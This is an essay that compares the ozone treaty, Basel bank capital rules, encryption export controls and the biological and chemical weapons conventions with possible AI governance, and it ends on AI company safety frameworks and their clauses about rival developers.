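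The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone is expected to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, blames its size on unusual weather and still expects recovery later this century.

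The treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products has turned out to be a bigger problem. Negotiators expected this use to decline and to leak very little. Instead it rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, compared with the assumed 0.5%. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

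### The CFC-11 episode

Countries report their own production and trade under the treaty, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. By 2010 the ban on CFC production covered the whole world. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had risen. It estimated the unexplained emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. That is little more than 1% of the weight of all CFCs produced worldwide in 1985, so the monitoring was sensitive enough to catch fairly small violations.

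Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements from stations on South Korean and Japanese islands. They combined frequent measurements with models of how air moves to work out which region the polluted air came from. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) used the same method to track the later fall. By 2019 global emissions were back near their 2008–2012 average, and eastern China accounted for about 60% of the drop, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. The rest of the drop probably came from places that no station covers, one of the scientists explained in NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*.

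Emissions fell soon after the discovery, which suggests that exposure worked, though air measurements can't show why producers stopped. But the rise began around 2013, about five years before anyone reported it. The parties still haven't fixed the gaps in monitoring coverage. At their November 2026 meeting, they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. They also discussed a similar mismatch for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, but only encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

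### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Montreal Protocol is an attractive precedent for AI governance, and two of the similarities are real. Fewer than six large companies dominated CFC production, just as a handful of developers lead frontier AI. Ozone loss harms people wherever the chemicals come from, and a catastrophe at one AI lab could similarly harm everyone.

The comparison with AI is much weaker when it comes to substitutes. Substitutes for CFCs were expensive by weight, but the chemical accounted for little of a refrigerator's price, and the new refrigerators kept food just as cold. Nobody has an equally capable and harmless replacement for a frontier model. No government expected CFCs to give it a military advantage, and they were a marginal business for DuPont, while frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

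DuPont's role is more relevant to rules on safeguards than to limits on development. If a law required strong safeguards and audits, the lab best at them might gain customers, which is one reason critics distrust Anthropic's support for regulation. But a rule can be good even if a company supports it for profit, and governments didn't let DuPont write the whole rule. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and set limits on HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand.

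Trade pressure might also partly work for an AI agreement. Members could deny outsiders advanced chips or customers, and bank regulators have used market access in a similar way. But the United States already restricts some chip exports to China, so it has already used part of that threat, and people can download open-weight models across borders.

Verification is probably the largest difference. Japan and South Korea needed no permission from Beijing to measure the air that reached their islands, but a training run releases nothing comparable that outsiders could measure. They can see a large data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't tell which model it is training or how dangerous that model is. An AI agreement would need inspectors or some other access, as the chemical weapons treaty does. It would also need to detect violations much faster. The ozone layer could tolerate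 five years of hidden CFC production on this scale, but the American lead over China in AI is much shorter than five years.

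## Bank capital rules and encryption export controls

After the aerosol ban, the United States again regulated its own companies while their foreign competitors were not bound by the same rules. In 1983 Congress ordered regulators to set minimum capital levels for American banks, and within five years the other main banking countries had agreed to a common minimum. In the 1990s the government stopped American companies from exporting strong encryption. Foreign companies and volunteers supplied it instead, and the government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

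### Why capital is expensive

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Suppose it makes $100 million of loans with $95 million from depositors and other lenders and $5 million from its shareholders. The $5 million is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay $3 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay $6 million, the bank can't pay back everyone it owes, and the remaining $1 million of losses falls on depositors or on whoever insures them. Caesar, in *Capital-Based Regulation and U.S. Banking Reform*, compares capital to the deductible on an insurance policy, because it absorbs the first losses and gives the owners a reason to be careful.

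Capital also affects what a bank has to charge. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks with $100 of assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If shareholders in both demand a 50% return, the first bank has to earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge less. A 50% return is unrealistic, but the second bank has this advantage at any rate of return. A government that requires its banks to hold more capital makes them safer but gives foreign banks a price advantage.

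### From an American law to the Basel Accord

In the early 1980s several Latin American countries could no longer service their debts. The nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors, but wanted tighter bank regulation in return. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 required regulators to set minimum capital levels. These bound only American banks, but the same section, in the U.S. Code's *Capital adequacy* (2000), also directs the Federal Reserve chair and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

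American bankers complained mostly about Japan. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005) reports that Japanese banks' share of international bank assets rose from 5% in 1980 to 38% in 1988, about three times the American share. By the end of the decade they had about a quarter of the Californian market. Holding little capital helped them lend cheaply, but so did low interest rates, a strong yen and Japan's large trade surplus, which the American bankers left out of their complaint.

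Japan's Ministry of Finance had tried to raise capital levels itself. In 1986 it asked banks to hold capital worth 4% of their assets, but it could not punish those that ignored it. Eight of the 13 big city banks let their capital ratios fall the next year.

American regulators proposed a risk-based capital rule in January 1986. When their banks objected that foreign rivals would escape it, the regulators turned to the Bank of England, whose banks faced the same Japanese competition in London. The two sides published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. It set out how to measure capital but left the minimum ratio for later, according to the American regulators' news release (OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve, 1987). The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed the hope that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow.

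The joint proposal never took effect. Lichtenstein (1988) explains in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* that American regulators put off final action until more countries joined. But Japanese banks feared that if Japan refused, they would lose access to New York and London, which any bank with international ambitions needed. Tamura says this left them no choice but to negotiate for better terms.

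Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares, bought long before at low prices, and wanted the unrealised gains to count as capital. American and British officials thought share prices were too volatile. The Japanese side replied that the joint formula ranked its banks far below American ones, even though the rating agency Moody's gave nine Japanese banks its highest rating and had downgraded many American banks. In the end, the Japanese side won a partial concession: banks could count 45% of these gains as a secondary form of capital.

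The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from 12 countries, published the final agreement, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, in July 1988. It required international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, with half of that capital in shareholders' equity and published reserves. To calculate its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by the weight for its type and adds the results.

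| $100 million of | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | $8 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Bonds of OECD governments | 0% | None |

The Basel Accord was not a treaty, and the Basel Committee had no legal power over anyone. Each country wrote the standard into its own rules and could set a higher one. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it, according to the Bank of England's *International Financial Regulation and Stability*.

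### Who gained from the Accord

Kapstein thinks the Accord solved a problem that all the countries shared. Banks operated globally, and national regulation could no longer keep them sound. Every country would benefit from better-capitalised banks, but each was tempted to loosen its own rules to win business, which he calls "competitive deregulation". In his account, market pressure, a growing common understanding of the risks, and American and British leadership led governments to overcome this temptation.

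Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American politicians had a domestic motive. They wanted to regulate American banks without making them less competitive, and an international standard let them do this by imposing costs on foreign banks. On this view, Japan would have preferred no agreement and accepted one only because the United States used its financial power to rule out the old arrangement.

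Investors did not expect the Accord to shift costs to Japanese banks. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63% from it, while the effect on shareholders of other banks was not significant. Investors' expectations don't show what American officials intended, however. Tamura adds that the Japanese ministry wanted stricter rules anyway and used the foreign pressure against its own banks, leaking selected news from the talks to frighten them into raising capital. The banks began to do so in April 1987, more than a year before the Accord.

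Oatley and Nabors seem to be right that the American and British threat produced the deal, since years of discussion in Basel had failed to produce a common minimum before it. Their account of who lost from the deal is much weaker, because Japan's largest loss came later and by accident, when Tokyo share prices collapsed from 1990 and wiped out much of the capital that Japan had fought to have counted.

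National supervisors, not inspectors from Basel, checked whether banks complied, and they could overlook violations. Tamura judges Japan's compliance in the 1990s ineffectual, because regulators tolerated bad loans and politicians intervened in 1998 to change the accounting rules. The supervisors nevertheless kept cooperating and later negotiated two larger agreements, Basel II and Basel III.

### What went wrong by 2008

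The weights were crude. A loan to a top-rated corporation and a loan to a heavily indebted start-up both required 8% capital, so a bank could earn more interest for the same capital by lending to the start-up. Oatley pointed this out years before the 2008 financial crisis, and also noted that banks could repackage loans as securities to reduce their required capital without reducing their risk. Under American rules adopted in 2001, a mortgage-backed security with a top credit rating had a weight of 20%. A bank that exchanged $100 million of mortgages for the same amount of these securities cut its required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million, though it still depended on homeowners making their payments.

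Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to measure risk more precisely by letting large banks use their own models. When house prices fell, many banks turned out to have far too little capital for the mortgage securities they held. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2013 that regulators had become too confident in firms' ability to measure and manage their risks.

When many countries adopt the same rule, they can all make the same mistake. Banks in many countries faced the same risk weights, so they had the same reason to buy the same securities. Similarly, if every AI lab had to pass the same safety tests and those tests missed a dangerous capability, every lab could miss it. Common rules are also slow to correct, because any change reopens the argument over which countries' banks will gain. Oatley described German officials delaying one revision to protect an advantage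 their banks had under the old rules.

### The retreat from the latest Basel rules

Basel III, the response to the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' capital requirements. Regulators agreed on its last parts in 2017 and 2019, and in 2023 American regulators proposed a version that would have increased the largest banks' requirements by nearly 20%. According to Kress's *Basel Endgame*, fierce opposition from the banks effectively ended the proposal. The Federal Reserve promised in 2024 to start again, but in July 2025 it was still unclear whether the United States would adopt the final rules.

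Other countries then slowed down. In 2025 Britain postponed its version until January 2027, and the EU postponed the trading-risk part of its own until the same date. Both pointed to American inaction. Meanwhile, American regulators lowered a separate capital requirement for the largest banks, effective April 2026. In *Basel Under Siege*, Christie (2025) asks whether an American withdrawal would end the idea of a level playing field.

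Banks made much the same complaint about competitiveness in 1987 and 2025. In 1987 it was an argument for making foreign banks accept a higher standard, and American regulators used their power over those banks to raise the common minimum. They didn't do this in 2025, when competitiveness had become an argument for lowering the standard at home.

The argument is also weaker than the banks suggest. Kress notes that large American banks have persistently earned a higher return on equity than large European ones, despite facing stricter requirements under the first Basel III rules. The 2023 plan is hard to compare with others because, as Davies (2024) points out, it involved a bigger increase than the EU's but from a lower base. Since the Basel Committee can't punish anyone, the main deterrent to an American exit is that other countries might penalise American banks in their own markets, as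 some European lawmakers have suggested.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

In the early 1990s American law treated encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 officials quickly approved mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. They set this limit so that American intelligence agencies could still read foreign communications. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version everywhere else.

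In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, tried one key after another until he found the one for a message encrypted with the export version. The search took eight days and used spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Another group had found the same key slightly earlier. Finding a 56-bit key would have taken Doligez's machines about 1,400 years, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

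Foreign customers could buy better encryption elsewhere. A 1999 survey by George Washington University researchers found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Some were free. Eric Young, an Australian programmer, co-wrote a free implementation of Netscape's encryption protocol that became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web later used. American code also got abroad, sometimes legally. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing printed encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs, although anyone abroad could type them in from the book.

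Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the question. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, accepted that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, which was valuable to intelligence agencies. But it concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them, beginning by making 56-bit products easy to export. It also found that the controls weakened security inside the United States, where they didn't legally apply, because companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product.

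At the end of 1996 the US government let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. It also tried to make its rule international. In December 1998 it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated arms export controls, to restrict mass-market encryption above 64 bits. But each member decided for itself how to apply the restriction, and France and Germany soon moved towards freer use of strong encryption. In January 2000 the United States allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries. It loosened the rules again that October, after the EU had removed most controls on trade among its own members.

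The controls also damaged cooperation on security. An American who sent encryption code to a foreign colleague risked breaking the law, so some shared projects wrote their encryption code without Americans. OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, kept its encryption development in Canada for this reason.

### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

Web servers and browsers had to support the weak ciphers to communicate with export versions, and many still supported them long after 2000. In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft revealed an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on which cipher to use. An attacker between them could change the browser's message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit RSA key, which is weak because RSA keys must be much longer than the keys described above to provide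 the same security. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this key even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could break the key in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same key for a long time, so breaking it once exposed many connections.

When the researchers first scanned websites with certificates that browsers trusted, more than a third were vulnerable. One was the website of the National Security Agency, the intelligence agency that had most wanted the export limits.

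Two months later a second team published Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computation on that prime, the team could break individual connections in about a minute. The attack worked against 7% of the million most popular websites. The controls had ended 15 years earlier, and most of the people they now endangered had never been intelligence targets.

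### Why one rule spread and the other collapsed

The most obvious difference is control of market access. Foreign banks wanted to operate in New York and London, so American and British regulators could make a capital standard a condition of entry. The encryption rule applied to products leaving the United States. Foreign buyers lost very little by choosing a German or Australian product instead, and each such purchase benefited a competitor the rule didn't cover. An AI law has some of the bank rule's leverage if it covers every model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it, and much less if it covers only models trained in that country.

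American encryption was also far easier to replace than American banking. Anyone with a textbook and some skill could write a strong cipher, and copies cost nothing. A bank needs a licence, depositors and supervisors, who are the model for Amodei's embedded evaluators. Frontier AI is somewhere in between, because few companies can train a frontier model but anyone can copy one with open weights. Advanced chips are much harder to copy than software or weights, which is one reason to expect export controls on them to last longer.

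Finally, capital rules made banks safer, while the encryption limit made products less safe for their buyers. Foreign regulators, such as Japan's Ministry of Finance, had their own reasons to want capital rules. But if safety were enough to make governments adopt a rule, more of them would have copied the aerosol ban.

All three differences pointed the same way in both cases, so the comparison can't show how much each one mattered. Many AI safeguards would score well on some and badly on others. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon protects the public, but most customers will never notice it, and a few will have a harmless question refused. Customers therefore have little reason of their own to prefer the safer model, so the government would have to rely more on market access.

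## The biological and chemical weapons treaties

Two arms control treaties show how verification affects cooperation between potential enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit military sites and private factories. The equipment for making both kinds of weapons also has peaceful uses, which would be a problem for an AI agreement too.

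### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Britain had proposed a treaty that summer. Its draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on what its staff intend. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

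The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing. The programme had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, many of them under civilian cover. Seven or eight standby factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. *Biological Weapons*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the programme's peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000.

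The Soviet Union had several reasons for its biological weapons programme besides taking advantage of American restraint, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Soviet generals feared a war with China, leading biologists wanted military money to catch up in genetic engineering, and many officials didn't believe that the American programme had ended. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists from the secret laboratories later described compulsory briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that they had to do the same.

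The briefings were false, but the United States had no good way to disprove them. It had even encouraged the suspicion through a double agent, who told Moscow until mid-1971 that a secret American programme continued. Leitenberg doubts that this affected the Soviet decision. Still, the episode shows that a lack of inspections also hurts honest states, which can't prove that they are complying.

Western governments got a detailed account of the programme only when the director of one of its laboratories defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991 to close the programme, while Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and agreed to open Russia's military laboratories, but talks on access broke down in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders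 in 2014. Foreigners did get into many of the civilian sites, because the United States and the EU were paying to convert them to peaceful work.

The treaty may still have done some good. Biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the negotiations in Geneva, gives the treaty much of the credit. It is hard to know how much credit the treaty deserves, because some governments that gave up these weapons also doubted they were useful in war.

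### The American rejection of 2001

Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a 218-page draft under which countries would declare certain facilities and accept visits to some of them. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support it, even with changes.

His first reason was that inspectors were unlikely to find anything. Mahley (2001) said in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Countries would declare only some of theirs, and inspectors would visit only some of those. If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 500 and received 50 visits a year, with both the declared and visited sites chosen at random, a given site would have a 0.5% chance of a visit each year. But a violator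 would leave its weapons laboratory off the list, so that laboratory would have no chance of a visit. Mahley contrasted this with chemical weapons, whose ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, and where failing to declare such a plant is suspicious in itself.

His other reasons concerned commercial and defence secrets. A biotechnology plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and its layout may make it more efficient than its rivals. Mahley also worried about the American biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described. He said that declaring all of it would expose sensitive information, while narrower declarations would let a violator hide its work.

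Inspectors could learn too much about honest companies while still learning too little about violators. An inspector can see how large a fermentation tank is, which is what a competitor wants to know, but not what its owner plans to grow in it next month.

Other governments had heard these arguments for years and still wanted the protocol. According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support it. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that the Clinton administration would have embraced it. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001), a State Department report on a congressional hearing, records former American ambassador James Leonard's testimony that even an imperfect protocol would make the United States safer.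 But the talks might have failed anyway, because some countries were demanding an end to export controls between members, a demand the United States would never have accepted.

### Verification talks since 2022

Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a result, and the treaty had 189 members by 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* notes that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. That December the group failed to finish its report.

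By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, but no country has to stand by any part until all of them accept the whole. CBW Events reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Countries also disagreed about export controls, as they had in 2001.

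If members adopt the report, it will create one body to review new science, another to organise technical assistance and a group to discuss verification, but there will still be no inspectors. In August, delegations were still arguing about whether the verification group could consider binding arrangements. The final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the whole process could implode.

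### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries outside it. Members must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. They must also declare civilian plants that handle more than certain quantities of chemicals in the following groups.

| Group | Peaceful use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent |
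| Schedule 2 | Limited | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War |
| Other organic chemicals | Ordinary industrial production | Plants making more than 200 tonnes a year |

In a routine inspection, OPCW inspectors visit a declared plant and compare its equipment and records with the declaration. They can also take samples. The OPCW uses independent laboratories for off-site analysis, and these must keep passing proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

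Routine visits wouldn't find a secret factory, so any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. The treaty's verification annex, published in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the later deadlines. The inspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It may dispute the boundary of the area, but it must give the inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the country agrees.

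### Managed access

The country also has a right to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, through a process called managed access. Staff may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. They may also let inspectors into only some of the buildings, provided the inspectors choose which. If illegal work is hidden in one of 20 buildings, inspectors who choose five have a 25% chance of entering it, and the country can't know in advance which five they will pick.

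In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered or closed off isn't part of a violation. It might lift one corner of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty's rules on confidential information are as binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

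Several countries held trial challenge inspections at their own sites. Britain held its trials at government sites that held military and intelligence secrets, and concluded that inspectors could have some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Inspectors in the trials grew suspicious when their hosts were too helpful. But Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that the trials used only about ten inspectors, far fewer than a large chemical complex might need. The hosts also weren't hiding real weapons, so the trials are better evidence that a country can protect its secrets than that inspectors would catch a determined violator.

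Chemical companies helped design the chemical weapons treaty's inspection rules. In the 1980s Iraq was attacking Iranian troops with chemical weapons, some of them made from ingredients that Western companies had sold, and the industry wanted nothing more to do with such weapons. It also expected any serious treaty to bring inspectors into its plants, and preferred to help write the rules. Companies in several countries held trial inspections at their own factories to find out what they needed to protect.

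Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the chemical weapons treaty because, like the Montreal Protocol, it restricts trade with countries that don't join. When the US Senate was considering ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry association estimated that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The biological weapons treaty offered drug companies no comparable benefit, and the main American pharmaceutical association opposed routine visits to their plants.

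### Destroyed stockpiles and broken promises

Eight members declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, of which Russia held about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final extended deadline. Other members could tolerate such long delays because OPCW inspectors were watching the destruction. Without the inspectors, the American delay would have looked much like a plan to keep the weapons.

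Syria is the worst failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But the declaration was incomplete, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several further attacks. One of these killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Russia had used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. The treaty's members took away Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild punishment. Inspectors got cooperation from the authorities in Damascus only after President Assad's government fell in December 2024.

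Russia seems to have cheated too. In March 2018, less than six months after it finished destroying its declared weapons, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Russia had never declared any Novichoks, and Britain held the Russian state responsible.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, in these two cases or any other. Tucker noted in 2002 that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for an inspection. He suggested that governments worry about revealing their intelligence sources and about provoking an inspection of their own sites in return. Inspectors can establish what happened, but governments have to be willing to send them and to act on what they find. Even so, the OPCW's evidence on Syria was public within a few years of the attacks, whereas the Soviet biological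 programme lasted almost two decades under the treaty before Moscow admitted to it.

### Whether AI is more like chemistry or biology

Inspecting AI would resemble inspecting the chemical industry if inspectors focused on data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training needs huge, visible sites and chips from very few suppliers, so governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 large companies. Many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, while the specialised goods under nuclear export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield mainly compares AI with nuclear energy, but he also cites the OPCW's inspections. He admits that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the computing needed.

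He also describes a check that resembles managed access. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the company's secrets are safe.

The comparison with biology fits better if inspectors need to know what a model can do. Finding out would require the deep access that McBride and Thierer expect rivals to refuse, and Mahley objected to the biological weapons protocol on similar grounds. McBride and Thierer add that the cost of training, which now keeps most countries and companies from building frontier models, is changing rapidly.

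Software is also easier to hide than microbes. The chemical inspectors' watch on departing vehicles would not stop a company from sending a model abroad over a cable, and 108 hours is enough time to delete files. Modifying a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so dangerous work could move to places that nobody would think to inspect.

Both comparisons are partly right, and which one matters more depends on the rule. A limit on the size of training runs is closer to the chemical weapons case, because inspectors could count chips and measure electricity before looking at anyone's code. If the rule instead banned models that can help to make a biological weapon, the biological case would be closer, since inspectors would find no sign of that ability outside the computer. The AI Futures Project's proposal to cap the share of compute that labs spend on capability research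 has elements of both. Inspectors could estimate a lab's total compute from outside, but they would need to see its work to tell capability research from safety research, which would require something like embedded evaluators.

McBride and Thierer may be right that rivals won't grant such access today. Chemical companies' trade secrets also looked like a serious obstacle in the 1980s, and trial inspections helped show which secrets needed protecting. The United States and the Soviet Union ran joint experiments in measuring nuclear tests. A government could hold trial inspections at its own AI labs before any treaty exists, to find out how much inspectors can learn without seeing a lab's most valuable code.

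## Company safety frameworks when a rival moves first

AI companies began writing safety frameworks before any government required them. Keeping a framework's promises can delay a company by months while its rivals carry on, so several large developers have written down what they might do if a rival is less careful.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt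 development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. Two days later, it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, which it described in *Safety overview* (2026). These included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

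OpenAI went from the first public warning to release in 27 days, and the test results changed what it did in that time, which is the purpose of a framework. But OpenAI also set the threshold, judged the evidence and decided which safeguards were enough. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

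### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below the thresholds they had set. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

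According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies promised in Seoul to manage risks effectively, be accountable, and be transparent to outsiders, including governments. Nobody could punish a company that broke these promises. Even without a law, rivals learned from each other and cooperated on common standards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as the parallel for two of its safety reports, and Meta's framework as an influence on how it chooses which risks to track.

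### What the frameworks say about rivals

The best-known competitor clause is in OpenAI's April 2025 revision. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It set four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
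3. It must find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately singled out the clause. Its conditions are stricter than some of the coverage implied, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in its framework of February 2025. It described its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't list conditions for departing from them. In its own framework, published the same month, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that safeguards couldn't prevent. If a rival's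 model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model wouldn't meet this threshold, so Meta could continue development without invoking an exception.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic started with the strictest position on rivals and has changed it the most.

| Version of the policy | When Anthropic would pause | How rivals affect this |
|---|---|---|
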